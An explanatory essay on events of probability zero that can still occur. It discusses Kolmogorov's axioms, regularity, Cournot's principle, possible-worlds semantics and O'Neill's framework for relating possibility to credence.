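# Possible events of probability zero: what they mean for modal logic, belief and inference

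## What is an event of probability zero, and can one happen?

An event of probability zero has a probability of exactly 0, the lowest possible value, but some such events can still happen when a problem has infinitely many outcomes. When a dart hits a board, its centre lands on some exact point. On the usual way of assigning probabilities, that point had probability 0 before the throw, as did every other point. In everyday talk, "it has zero probability" and "it can't happen" mean much the same, and treating them as equivalent causes no trouble with dice and cards. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about possible events of probability zero for most of a century. People use probabilities to decide how confident to be and what to do, but there is no obvious rule for either when an event has probability 0 and might still occur.

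### Outcomes, events and measures

The standard framework for probability comes from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book, the *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*. It begins with a sample space, the set of outcomes under consideration. For one roll of a die, the sample space is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a set of outcomes, so "an even number" is {2, 4, 6}, and the event happens if the actual outcome belongs to the set. A probability measure assigns each event a number from 0 to 1.

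Tariel-Adam (2026), in *An event is a set, not a number*, reports from teaching experience that thirteen-year-olds who have "done probability" often answer with a fraction when asked what an event is. This mistake is mostly harmless in school, but the topic of this report depends on distinguishing the set from the number assigned to it. The impossible event is the empty set, which contains no outcomes. An event of probability 0 is any set assigned the number 0, and it may contain many outcomes.

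Probabilities are never negative, and the whole sample space has probability 1. Finite additivity requires that if two events are disjoint (they share no outcomes), the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to an infinite sequence of disjoint events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, so that the probability that at least one of them happens is the infinite sum P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …. Kolmogorov added an equivalent form of countable additivity as his sixth and last axiom. He wrote that it is "hardly possible to explain its empirical meaning" and that he adopted it because it had proved expedient (translated by Shafer and Vovk in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, 2006).

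Mathematicians call an event of probability zero "null", though O'Neill (2014) prefers "insignificant" in *An Exposition of Possibility and Probability*. An event of probability 1 is called "almost sure" because some outcomes may still lie outside it.

### A dart and a coin

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, gives two examples that together show most of what is puzzling about events of probability zero. In one, someone is sure that the centre of a dart will land on a square board, and she treats equal areas of the board as equally likely. What probability should she give to the centre landing on the vertical line that cuts the board exactly in half?

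If we draw a strip around the line, one tenth as wide as the board, the dart lands in the strip with probability 1/10. The line lies wholly inside the strip, so the probability of hitting the line is at most 1/10. A strip one thousandth as wide as the board lowers that bound to 1/1,000. In the same way, the probability is at most 1/n for every positive whole number n. The only non-negative real number that small is 0, so the dart hits the line with probability 0.

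Equal areas make the arithmetic easy, but the argument also works without them. Hoek (2021), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, gives a version with a spinner whose pointer comes to rest at some angle. If the pointer has chance x of stopping in a given arc around an angle, then unless that angle is somehow "supermagnetic", a small enough arc around it will have a chance below x/2, a smaller one a chance below x/4, and so on, however lopsided the spinner is.

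The other example is a fair coin tossed forever. To land heads every time, it must land heads on the first n tosses, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. For 20 tosses, that is 1/1,048,576. The probability of endless heads must be at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, and 1/2ⁿ approaches 0 as n grows, so endless heads also has probability 0. The same is true of a coin biased towards heads, although the probability shrinks more slowly. If each toss lands heads with probability 0.9, a hundred heads in a row has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

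Easwaran argues from symmetry that these things can happen. Nothing about the middle line keeps the dart off it, and every vertical line deserves the same treatment. The point is clearer for the coin, since there is nothing special about heads. Hoek notes that the same bound applies to a sequence that starts HTTHHT and continues in any way at all. If probability 0 made endless heads impossible, it would make every other endless sequence impossible too, and the coin could not produce any outcome. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* applies the same reasoning to continuous quantities, where each exact value has probability 0 but must still be possible, or no measurement could ever have a result. Someone could still insist that only some of the sequences are possible, but they would have to explain which ones, and the set-up gives no basis for choosing.

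### Why cleverer numbers don't help

A short counting argument shows that no distribution of probability in the dart example, however uneven, can give every point a positive probability.

In any collection of disjoint events, at most one can have probability above 1/2, since two would add up to more than 1. At most two can have probability above 1/3. In general, fewer than k can have probability above 1/k, because k such events would together have a probability greater than 1. Any positive number, however small, is above 1/k for some k. So one can list all the events in the collection that have positive probability, starting with any above 1/2, then adding those above 1/3 that are not there yet, then those above 1/4, and so on. Each step adds only finitely many events, so every event with positive probability has a definite place on the list, even if the list never ends.

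Mathematicians call a collection countable if it fits on a list like this. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points of a line don't fit on one, and the endless sequences of heads and tails don't either. Any probability measure that assigns a probability to every single point of a dart board therefore assigns 0 to all but countably many of them. O'Neill states this as a theorem about partitions, with the corollary that if uncountably many of the events are possible, infinitely many possible events have probability 0. The proof assumes only finite additivity, not fairness or symmetry, and it isn't specific to dart boards.

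The whole board can have probability 1 even though every point has probability 0, because countable additivity only lets us add probabilities along a list. A countable union of null events therefore has probability 0, but the board has too many points to list. An uncountable union of null events can have any probability. For example, the left half of the board consists entirely of null points and has probability 1/2. When the outcomes can be listed, they need not have probability 0, since they can be given the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1.

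The definition of a finite probability space also allows an outcome to have probability 0, as Tariel-Adam points out. O'Neill's example is a coin that might land balanced on its edge. Someone can give heads 1/2, tails 1/2 and edge 0 while granting that edge could happen, perhaps because she thinks it so rare that its share of the tosses would approach zero in the long run. That is a weaker belief than thinking it impossible. But she chose the zero, and could instead give edge one in a million and slightly reduce the other two. With a continuum of points she has no such choice, because the counting argument shows that they can't all have positive probability.

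### Regularity, and two ambiguous words

Many philosophers have objected that probability 0 ought to mean impossible. They defend regularity, the principle that only impossible events have probability 0. Older writers often called this principle "strict coherence". A measure that obeys it is a regular measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists Harold Jeffreys, John Kemeny, Abner Shimony and Robert Stalnaker among its advocates, and describes the motive as a kind of open-mindedness, a readiness to respond to evidence.

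Mathematicians also use "regular" in two other senses, neither of which concerns possibility. A regular Borel measure is one whose value on a set can be approximated by open sets from outside and compact sets from inside. A regular conditional probability is a way of choosing conditional probabilities so that for each outcome they form a probability measure. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) uses the term in this second sense. The uniform measure on the dart board is a regular Borel measure, but it is not regular in the philosophers' sense, because it assigns probability zero to every point even though the dart could land on any of them.

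Whether regularity is plausible depends on what "impossible" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition of logical possibility as consistency with the laws of logic. Its *Varieties of Modality* (2012) calls a proposition metaphysically possible if it is true in some possible world, that is, in some maximally specific way the world could have been. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* defines epistemic possibility relative to a body of information instead of laws, so something is epistemically possible for a person if her information does not rule it out. Endless heads is logically possible, and it is metaphysically possible if an endless series of tosses is. It stops being epistemically possible for anyone who sees the first toss land tails.

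"Probability" is also ambiguous. It can mean chance, a physical feature of a set-up that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, like the chance that a radium atom decays within a given time, or credence, a person's degree of confidence. Hoek's spinner argument is about chance. Easwaran's dart argument is about credence, and so is O'Neill's whole discussion, which pairs each person's credences with the set of outcomes that the same person does not know to be false. Suppose a coin has landed heads under a cup. The chance that it landed tails is now zero, but a person who hasn't looked cannot rule tails out and should give it a credence of 1/2. Tails looks like a possible event of probability zero only if we combine chance with epistemic possibility, and nobody would count that as an interesting case. The natural forms of regularity therefore use the kind of possibility that fits the kind of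 probability. Easwaran states the principle for credence and what a person cannot rule out, while *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) states it for chances and possible outcomes.

### Should anyone expect it?

Even if the dart can hit the line, nobody would advise betting on it. Jacob Bernoulli argued in 1713 that one may treat a very high probability as "moral certainty". In 1843 the French mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot went further. He observed that a heavy cone could in principle balance on its tip but never will, because the probability is vanishingly small. He thought that probability theory connects with the world only by treating such events as physically impossible. The resulting rule is that an event of very small or zero probability, if someone singles it out in advance, will not happen on a single trial. Some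 writers since the Second World War have called this Cournot's principle. Kolmogorov included a more careful version in the *Grundbegriffe* as his Principle B, under which one can be "practically certain" that the event will not occur.

The French mathematician Émile Borel, whose figures Shafer and Vovk report, suggested treating probabilities as negligible below one in a million for ordinary human affairs, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. Twenty heads in a row, at 1 in 1,048,576, is just negligible on the human scale. A hundred in a row, at about 8 × 10⁻³¹, is negligible for the Earth but not for the cosmos. Any such cut-off is a matter of judgement, though a probability of zero falls below all of them. Some recent statements do without a cut-off. In *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026), the expectation that the event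 will not happen grows stronger as its probability gets smaller.

The principle depends on the words "in advance". If you toss a fair coin twenty times, the exact sequence you get had a probability of 1/1,048,576. If you toss it forever, the sequence you get had probability 0, yet some sequence has to occur. Without the qualification, the principle "does not hold water", as *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) puts it, because very improbable events happen all the time. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) takes the objection further in a discussion of quantum theory. If every single history of a system is improbable enough, a literal reading of the principle would rule out all of them, so nothing could happen at all.

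Suppose that a friend writes down a sequence of twenty results before the tossing starts, and the coin then produces that sequence. Almost anyone would suspect the coin or the friend. Statisticians apply the principle in the same way. According to *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), if a model gives effectively zero probability to a prespecified event and the event happens, the model must be wrong. The same sequence written down afterwards would be evidence of nothing. The number of sequences written down beforehand also matters. If the friend writes down 524,288 of them, half of all possible sequences, the chance of a match is one half. Kolmogorov made the general point that each of a great many predictions can be practically certain even though it is not practically certain that all of them are true.

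When a dart is in the air, one should in a sense fully expect an event of probability 0, because the dart must land on some point and each point has probability 0 of being hit. But nobody should expect any particular event of probability 0 that she can name beforehand. Cournot's phrase "physically impossible" blurs this distinction a little. In the 1760s Jean d'Alembert had drawn a similar conclusion about a run of a hundred identical results, that it might be metaphysically possible but had never happened and never would. This is a sensible prediction about runs, but if the same reasoning showed that a coin can't produce one, it would rule out every other sequence too. Each mixed sequence of a hundred tosses is exactly as improbable as the run, and some sequence must occur whenever anybody tosses a coin a hundred times.

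### Kolmogorov's odd remark

An event with a tiny positive probability becomes likely over enough independent trials. If it has a one-in-a-million chance on each trial, it has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million trials. Does repetition also make an event likely when its probability is exactly 0?

Kolmogorov seems to have thought that an event of probability zero might happen. In the two pages of the *Grundbegriffe* on how probability relates to experience, he first notes that P(A) = 0 does not make A impossible. He then makes the much stronger claim that P(A) = 0 means only that A is practically impossible on one particular trial, and "by no means implies" that A will not occur in a sufficiently long series of trials. A might, for instance, happen once in n trials, with a frequency of 1/n.

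Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a note dated August 2026, shows just how far this can be right. Let A₁ be the event that A happens on the first trial, A₂ that it happens on the second, and so on. The probability of a union never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities, so

P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) = 0.

That one-line argument needs only finite additivity, and it holds whether or not the trials are independent. If the number of trials is fixed beforehand, the probability that A happens at least once is 0 for a million trials, just as it is for one. With countable additivity, the probability is still 0 for an infinite series of trials, so Kolmogorov's remark is wrong on the standard axioms.

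But it appears in his book before the axiom that yields countable additivity. Vovk asks whether the first five axioms allow it when the series is open-ended, and they do. An endless series of trials can be written as an endless string of 0s and 1s, with 1 for a trial on which A happens and 0 for a trial on which it doesn't. Let eₙ be the string whose only 1 is in the nth place. Suppose a person is sure that the string will be one of e₁, e₂, and so on, so that A will happen exactly once, but gives each of them probability 0.

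Vovk turns that attitude into a measure by using a free ultrafilter, which sorts all sets of whole numbers into "big" and "small". Exactly one of any set and its complement is big. Every subset of a small set is small, every set with just one number is small, and the union of finitely many small sets is small. An event has probability 1 if the set of k for which eₖ belongs to it is big, and probability 0 otherwise. Two disjoint sets are never both big, so finite additivity holds. The event "A happens on trial n" contains eₖ only when k = n, so it has probability 0. "A happens sooner or later" contains every eₖ, so it has probability 1. Countable additivity fails, because "A happens sooner or later" is the union of the events "A happens on trial n", whose probabilities sum to 0.

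A person with these probabilities gives probability 1 to A's happening eventually, but also gives probability 1 to its not happening within any fixed number of trials. Vovk proves that the trials are independent under this measure, so a hidden link between them does not explain this odd combination. If she stops at the trial where A first occurs, say trial n, the frequency of A so far is 1/n, as in Kolmogorov's text.

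This proves that the remark is consistent with part of the theory, which falls well short of a reason to believe it. The extra chance that the measure gives A makes no difference to any experiment whose length is fixed in advance, because every prediction about it is the same as if A never happened. Nobody can write the ultrafilter down either, since its existence rests on the axiom of choice or something similarly non-constructive. Kolmogorov may have had second thoughts about the remark, as the 1974 Russian edition lacks both the words "by no means" and the example of 1/n.

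Kolmogorov's remark can also be read in a more down-to-earth way. Borel and his French colleagues treated the vanishingly small as only an idealisation of the very small. If "0" is shorthand for one in ten billion, the event may well occur in a long enough series of trials, and the remark becomes common sense. Vovk doubts that so rigorous a writer as Kolmogorov meant anything so loose, and the doubt seems fair. But the idea is worth taking seriously whoever held it.

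### Does finite precision make the problem go away?

If zero is only ever an idealisation, possible events of probability zero might be an artefact of the mathematics. Nobody has ever observed a dart exactly on a line. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a dart that lands exactly 2 cm from the centre of the board. To the nearest centimetre, the reading is "2" for any distance between 1.5 and 2.5 cm, which has a probability of 20% in the example. To the nearest tenth of a centimetre, the reading "2.0" has a probability of 3%. Each further digit cuts the probability about tenfold, but it never reaches 0, because no reading has infinitely many digits.

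Cournot warned, in a passage in *English Translation of Cournot's "Exposition de la théorie des chances"* (2019), that averaging more and more measurements cannot improve precision past a certain limit. On this view, a continuous distribution is a convenient approximation to a finite table of readings, which is roughly how *Random Variables aren't Random* (2025) presents it. Similarly, nobody tosses a coin infinitely many times. Kolmogorov agreed about the observations, writing that any actual observable process yields only finitely many events and that infinite spaces are idealised models.

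This is correct about what people observe, but Hoek replies that an outcome is different from a reading of it. Let C be the spinner's centre of gravity, P the pointer's centre of mass before the spin, and P′ its centre of mass afterwards. These three points fix one exact angle, whether or not anyone can measure it. The pointer's boundary may be vague, so that many slightly different lumps of matter could equally well count as "the pointer". In that case, each lump fixes its own exact angle. Similarly, the dart's exact position had probability zero, even though the reading of 2.00 cm it produced has a positive probability.

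The reply assumes that space is continuous and that bodies have exact centres, which physicists might one day reject. Hoek, in an argument about the sizes of infinite sets, falls back on the claim that a merely possible spinner would be enough. That seems right here too, because showing that a possible event can have probability 0 doesn't require an actual example. Even less is needed for credence. Easwaran, following the philosopher Alan Hájek, holds that a theory of rational credence has to handle such a set-up if a rational person could take it seriously. People who wonder exactly where a dart will land can do so, since they generally don't know that space is discrete.

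Hoek concedes that if determinism is true, and if it rules out chances other than 0 and 1, then only one angle was ever possible for the spinner and its chance was 1. No possible event would then have chance zero, but some could still have credence zero, because whoever pushes the spinner doesn't know at which angle it will stop.

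## How do possible worlds separate "possible" from "has positive probability"?

To say that the dart can hit the middle line, although the probability is 0, we need a meaning for "can" that does not come from probability. Modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, supplies one. Its usual semantics, due to Saul Kripke, uses possible worlds and an accessibility relation. This relation determines which worlds count as possible from a given world (Frisch and Haddawy, *Probability as a Modal Operator*, 2013). "Possibly p" is true at a world if p is true at some world accessible from it. "Necessarily p" is true there if p is true at every accessible world.

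For someone who hasn't looked at the coin under the cup, two worlds are accessible, one with heads and one with tails. "Necessarily, the coin shows heads or tails" is true, but "necessarily heads, or necessarily tails" is false because neither result holds in both worlds. Similarly, "heads or tails" has probability 1, although neither result does by itself. Frisch and Haddawy conclude that the scale from 0 to 1 runs from impossibility to necessity, not from falsity to truth.

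That describes the coin well but is wrong for the dart. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one accessible world, whatever that world's probability.

### Whose worlds, and do they exist?

The worlds in O'Neill's framework are outcomes in a sample space, and its possibilities and probabilities both describe what one person is in a position to think. The framework does not depend on David Lewis's claim in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that other possible worlds exist just as ours does. Whether a dart hits the line in some other universe has no bearing on whether that person can rule out a hit in this one.

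Metaphysical possibility would also fit badly with credence. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematical truths are usually taken to be necessary, so the conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A person who doesn't know which might reasonably have a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture and 0.1 in its negation. She then gives positive probability to something that is true in no metaphysically possible world. Both answers are still epistemically possible for her, because she can't rule out either.

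### O'Neill's framework

Let S be the sample space, and let W, the possibility space, be the set of outcomes in S that the person does not know to be false. An event is possible if it contains at least one outcome in W, and certain if it contains every outcome in W. O'Neill's possibility function ∇ equals 1 for possible events and 0 for all others. An event is certain exactly when ∇ equals 0 for its complement.

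If the person can't rule out that the coin will balance on its edge, W is {heads, tails, edge}, so "edge" is possible and "heads or tails" is not certain. If she knows that it can't balance, W shrinks to {heads, tails}, so "edge" is impossible and "heads or tails" is certain. We can settle this without giving any outcome a probability.

O'Neill then connects the two notions with an "axiom of correspondence", under which every impossible event has probability 0. O'Neill argues that a person should leave out of her decisions whatever she knows can't happen, and that the events she can leave out are exactly those with probability 0. If W itself has a probability, the axiom is equivalent to P(W) = 1, because the outcomes outside W form the largest impossible event, and if that event has probability 0, so does every other impossible event.

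An event with positive probability must be possible, since otherwise the axiom would give it probability 0. The axiom also makes a certain event almost sure, because its complement contains nothing in W.

The converse of the axiom, that an event of probability 0 is impossible, is regularity applied to credence and to what a person can't rule out. The framework does not include this converse. A person who gives "edge" probability 0 but keeps it in W satisfies the axiom of correspondence but violates regularity.

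The axiom seems hard to deny when both notions are about one person's knowledge, but it is more controversial for chance and metaphysical possibility. Leibniz wrote in 1678 that probability is a degree of possibility. Salmón reads this as a claim about metaphysical possibility and calls it a misconception. He rejects even the thesis that whatever has a positive chance is metaphysically possible. By contrast, Mellor (2000), in *Possibility, chance and necessity*, takes chances to measure a contingent, "factual" kind of possibility. In his example, if the horse Pink Gin has zero chance of winning the Derby, then in fact it cannot win. This sounds harmless for a race with few runners, but it would also mean that a dart cannot hit any point on a board, because each point has zero chance of being hit.

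### Where the two notions come apart

The union of a collection of events is the event that at least one of them happens. It contains an outcome in W only if one of those events does, so a union of impossible events is impossible, however many there are. A union of events with probability 0 is guaranteed to have probability 0 only if there are countably many of them, and a dart board has uncountably many points.

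This gives an argument for possible events of probability zero that doesn't rely on symmetry. Suppose every point of the board has probability 0. If every point were impossible, the whole board would be impossible, and the axiom of correspondence would give it probability 0. But the board has probability 1, so some points are possible. Uncountably many are, because if W were countable, it would be a countable union of points with probability 0, and P(W) would be 0 instead of 1.

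Frisch and Haddawy show the difference with two formulas about picking a real number between 0 and 1. In the first, each number has probability 0 of being picked, and with probability 1 some number is picked. Both parts can be true together. The second replaces "probability 0" with "necessarily not" and "probability 1" with "necessarily", so that each number is necessarily not picked, yet necessarily some number is. No structure of possible worlds makes this true, because if some number is picked in an accessible world, then a particular number is picked there, and so it was possible to pick that number.

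### Zaman's way of keeping zero impossible

O'Neill's definition of a possible event depends on the assumption that an infinite disjunction ("this, or this, or this, …" without end) is false if every statement in it is false. Zaman (1987) drops this assumption in *On the Impossibility of Events of Zero Probability*.

Let X be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each number x in that interval, let Q(x) be the statement "X will take the value x". Zaman counts the disjunction of the statements Q(x) for all x in a set as false if the set has probability 0 and as true if it has probability 1. Every Q(x) is then false, although "X will take some value between 0 and 1" is true.

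Zaman defends this by arguing that it isn't a contradiction in ordinary logic, which combines only finitely many sentences at a time. An infinite disjunction is a new sentence, and further rules are needed to connect its truth with the truth of its parts. Zaman's comparison with the axiom of choice is loose, since that axiom is about choosing a member from every set in a collection at once. Zaman also makes a better comparison, with what logicians call ω-inconsistency. A theory can prove of each whole number that it lacks some property, and also prove that some number has the property. No finite proof derives a contradiction from these theorems.

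But such a theory is true only of structures that contain additional "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and the rest, not of the ordinary whole numbers. Similarly, Zaman's statements can all be true only if X takes a value that isn't one of the ordinary numbers between 0 and 1. X was supposed to take one of those, so at least one of the statements will be false whatever happens. Zaman finds the position plausible because, for any x fixed beforehand, we would be prepared to say that we will never observe it, even in countably many repetitions. This is a good reason not to expect any particular x, but it is a weaker claim than that x can't occur.

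Zaman says that after someone observes X = x₀, Q(x₀) is still false, but "X lies between x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε" is now true for every positive ε. This conflicts with his rule if the usual axioms still hold after the observation. Suppose the observer gives probability 1 to each of the intervals with ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The only point in all of them is x₀, so countable additivity gives x₀ probability 1, and by the rule Q(x₀) is true. Zaman could avoid this by allowing only one value of ε, the precision of the instrument. The observer would then know that X lies in some short interval, and every point in it could still have probability 0.

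The larger problem is that an event can be possible even though each of its outcomes is impossible. O'Neill's W would be empty for the dart, but "the dart hits the board" would still be possible. We would have to apply possibility directly to sets of outcomes, and we could no longer explain it by pointing to an outcome that might be the actual one.

Some logicians do without complete worlds. Possibility semantics, surveyed by Holliday (2024), uses partial possibilities that can leave questions open. A partial possibility can make "the dart lands on the left or the right half" true without settling which, as long as we can always refine it into one that does. For a dart board, these possibilities can be regions instead of points. But this still doesn't make Zaman's disjunction true. If no region, however small, settles that the dart is at a given exact point, then no refinement makes any of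 the statements about points true, so their disjunction is false too. "The dart hits the board" can be true only if we don't read it as a disjunction about points.

*On the foundations of logic and probability, II. Modal probability spaces* (Cosyns, 2026) carries out a programme of this kind within standard measure theory. It is motivated by an objection to the existence of non-empty events of probability 0. Mathematicians often treat events as the same if they differ only by a set of probability 0, which is convenient, but Cosyns remarks that those sets still exist. His models use a sample space built from statements, where each statement corresponds to a region. An event is "impossible" if it is nowhere dense, meaning that every open region contains a smaller open region that doesn't overlap the event.

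On an ordinary line, being nowhere dense is not the same as having probability 0. The fractions between 0 and 1 have total length 0, but every interval in that range contains some, so they are not nowhere dense. We can also cover all those fractions with open intervals of total length at most 1/2 and remove the intervals. What remains is nowhere dense, because it contains no fraction and so no interval, but its length is at least 1/2. In Cosyns's specially built spaces, an event has probability 0 if and only if it is nowhere dense, and the only statement with probability 0 is the contradictory one.

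Cosyns acknowledges that this excludes every probability space that is neither of the special kind, called hyperstonean, nor covered by a space of that kind. Hyperstonean spaces can still contain non-empty sets of probability 0, and Cosyns gives an example, but these sets don't correspond to statements. When the probability is spread out as it is on a dart board, each point of the new space is nowhere dense and so "impossible", although together the points make up the whole space. Zaman's approach has the same drawback, in a less well-behaved setting.

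### When can the two notions be made to agree?

"Possible" and "has positive probability" agree in school problems because, as Tariel-Adam observes, teachers choose models in which every outcome has positive probability. Tariel-Adam adds that "probability 0" and "impossible" coincide only in such models. In the example of the coin with an edge, if "edge" has probability 0, we can delete it from the sample space, and every non-empty event that remains has positive probability. O'Neill calls this a reduction, which keeps some event of probability 1, discards the outcomes outside it, and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

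O'Neill's Theorem 5 is meant to state when a reduction can make the two notions coincide. As worded, it requires only that a countable family of events generates all the events of positive probability, meaning that we can build them from the family by taking complements and countable unions and intersections. This condition is too weak, because a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 satisfies it. The intervals with fractions as endpoints form a countable family and generate all the usual events on the line. But any reduction can discard only a set of probability 0, so the remaining set has probability 1 and contains uncountably many possible points, each with probability 0.

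The mistake in the proof is to infer that if a countable family generates the events, some countable family of disjoint events does too. Overlapping intervals can generate a single point as the intersection of a shrinking sequence, but a countable family of disjoint events generates only unions of its members, with or without the set of points outside them all. To generate every single point, the family would need each point, except perhaps one, as a separate member, and there are too many points for a countable family.

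We could also make "possible" and "has positive probability" agree by discarding most events. If we keep only "left half", "right half", the whole board and the empty set, every non-empty event has positive probability. But this works for any probability space, so a theorem that allowed it would be trivial.

As before, assume that W has a probability and that P(W) = 1. An event is indivisible if it is non-empty and contains no smaller non-empty event. A correct condition is that some event of probability 1 splits into countably many indivisible events, each with positive probability. A reduction makes possibility and positive probability coincide exactly when this condition holds.

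To show that the condition is enough, suppose an event S₀ splits in this way into A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Any non-empty event E inside S₀ overlaps some Aᵢ. The overlap is a non-empty event inside Aᵢ, so it is the whole of Aᵢ. E therefore contains Aᵢ, and P(E) is at least P(Aᵢ), which is positive. E is also possible by the axiom of correspondence, so every non-empty event in the reduced space is possible and has positive probability. An almost sure event there has an empty complement, so it is certain.

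Suppose a reduction to S₀ has made the two notions coincide. We can also discard any outcomes outside W without losing any probability. Every non-empty event that remains is possible, so it has positive probability. Pick an outcome x and let m be the greatest lower bound of the probabilities of events containing x. For each whole number n, choose an event containing x whose probability is at most m + 1/n, and let B be the intersection of all these events. B contains x, so its probability is exactly m, and m is positive because B isn't empty.

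If we could divide B into two non-empty events, one of them would contain x and have probability at least m. The other would then have probability 0, which is impossible for a non-empty event here. So B is indivisible. Two indivisible events that overlap must be identical, since the overlap is a non-empty event inside both. The remaining space therefore splits into disjoint indivisible events of positive probability, and there are only countably many of them, by the counting argument for the dart board.

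By O'Neill's theorem, a countable W always meets this condition. If single outcomes are events, for instance, we keep the outcomes in W with positive probability and discard the rest, whose probabilities sum to 0. But even a small continuous part in the distribution is enough to break the condition. For example, a machine that prints 0 half the time and otherwise prints a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has one indivisible event of probability 1/2. The other half of the probability is spread over numbers that each have probability 0.

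Even a successful reduction doesn't show that the discarded outcomes were impossible. O'Neill makes the more modest claim that they are "inconsequential". Someone who deletes "edge" has learned nothing new about coins, so "edge" is still in W. By contrast, when someone learns that the coin has landed heads, tails leaves W because she now knows it to be false. Tariel-Adam describes conditioning as a change in the measure that leaves the events as they were. On this view, a reduction changes nothing. To condition on S₀, we divide P(E ∩ S₀) by P(S₀), which is 1, and the result is P(E), so the edge still has probability 0 and is still possible.

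### A coin that never lands on its edge

O'Neill's main statistical example is an experiment repeated infinitely many times, with finitely many kinds of result on each trial. The long-run proportion of a result is the limit of its share of the first k trials as k grows. Suppose a person's probabilities are exchangeable, meaning they don't depend on the order of results, so she gives heads-heads-tails the same probability as tails-heads-heads. By a standard theorem, she can then treat the trials as independent given the long-run proportions, with each result's proportion as its probability on a single trial.

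Her probability for "edge" on the next toss is therefore the average of the values its long-run proportion might take, weighted by her credences. Since none of these values is negative, she gives "edge" probability 0 on the next toss exactly when she gives probability 1 to its long-run proportion being 0.

O'Neill goes further and says that exchangeability keeps the rate constant, which rules out a possible result with a long-run frequency of zero and so makes every result of probability 0 impossible. That doesn't follow, because exchangeability is a condition on P and places no restriction on W, the set of possible sequences. Suppose the tosses are independent, with probability 1/2 each for heads and tails and 0 for edge. These probabilities are exchangeable. Let W contain every endless sequence of heads, tails and edges. W has probability 1, so the axiom of correspondence holds. One of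 the sequences in W has an edge on the third toss and never again, so an edge is possible even though its probability is 0 and its long-run frequency in that sequence is zero.

A result with positive probability can also have a long-run frequency of zero. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, every toss could land tails, even though heads has probability 1/2 on each toss.

A statement close to O'Neill's is true. With exchangeable probabilities and countable additivity, almost surely no result both occurs and has a long-run proportion of 0. If the proportion is 0, each trial has probability 0 of giving that result, and those probabilities sum to 0 over the whole series.

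Countable additivity is essential here. Under the finitely additive measure that Vovk built to make sense of Kolmogorov's remark, every prediction about a fixed number of trials is the same as if the event A never happened. The trials are therefore exchangeable, meaning that reordering finitely many results doesn't change their probability. Yet A almost surely occurs exactly once, with a long-run frequency of 0. So without countable additivity, exchangeability doesn't even make such a result improbable.

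O'Neill is more careful with another group of sequences, those in which the long-run proportion of heads doesn't exist. Suppose a coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The proportion of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. O'Neill says that a sequence with a proper limit is almost sure but not certain in the usual models, and sets the others aside for convenience. "Edge" should be treated the same way, as a possibility that is set aside for convenience. To rule it out, the person would have to know that the coin can't balance, or adopt regularity for single tosses as an extra assumption.

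### Possibility and probability for the same person

So far W has depended on what one person knows, but in ordinary talk, what "might" be the case often depends on what other people know too. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie says that Laura might be in the living room. Julia replies that Laura left for Hungary that morning, and Katie takes back her remark. The remark was consistent with the information Katie had when she made it, but she seems right to count it as a mistake.

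Ian Hacking proposed an even wider notion in 1967. *Belief Contexts and Epistemic Possibility* (Kochiras, 2006) traces the debate that followed. In Hacking's example, the mate of a salvage ship makes errors in working from an old log and says a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would show the ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking thinks the mate's statement is false. On his definition, a state of affairs is possible if nobody knows that it does not obtain and "no practicable investigations would establish that it does not obtain".

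Paul Teller objected that an expectant father can truly say that his child may be a boy and may be a girl, even though a medical test could settle the matter. Kochiras adds that Hacking confuses physical and epistemic possibility. The log shows that the ship could not have reached the bay, but for all the mate knows, it may be there.

Whoever is right about the word, Hacking's notion does not fit an individual's probabilities. Suppose the mate gives the bay a credence of 0.3. A practicable investigation would rule the bay out, so it is impossible in Hacking's sense but has probability 0.3. The axiom of correspondence fails, although the mate's only mistake was in his arithmetic. The axiom also fails for the father, who makes no mistake. He gives "boy" and "girl" a credence of about 1/2 each, but a test that nobody has run would rule one of them out, so that one is impossible in Hacking's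 sense.

More generally, O'Neill argues that an event is impossible relative to what other people know, or to what an investigation would show, if that information rules out every outcome in the event. This holds whatever probability a person without the information gives it. The opposite mismatch is just as easy to produce. If we combine the mate's possibilities with the credences of someone who has read the log properly, the bay is possible but has probability zero, even though there are only a few places to search.

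We could restore the axiom by basing both notions on C, but O'Neill objects that every probability would then implicitly include information that the person doesn't have. The mate would have to give the bay a credence of 0 before finding his error, and the only way to tell him how would be to correct the error for him.

Using the same person throughout doesn't remove every mismatch, because W depends on what the person knows and credences depend on what the person believes. Suppose the wreck is in a second bay, but the mate is convinced it isn't and gives that bay a credence of 0. He can't know something false, so the second bay still belongs to his W. It has probability 0 only because he is overconfident.

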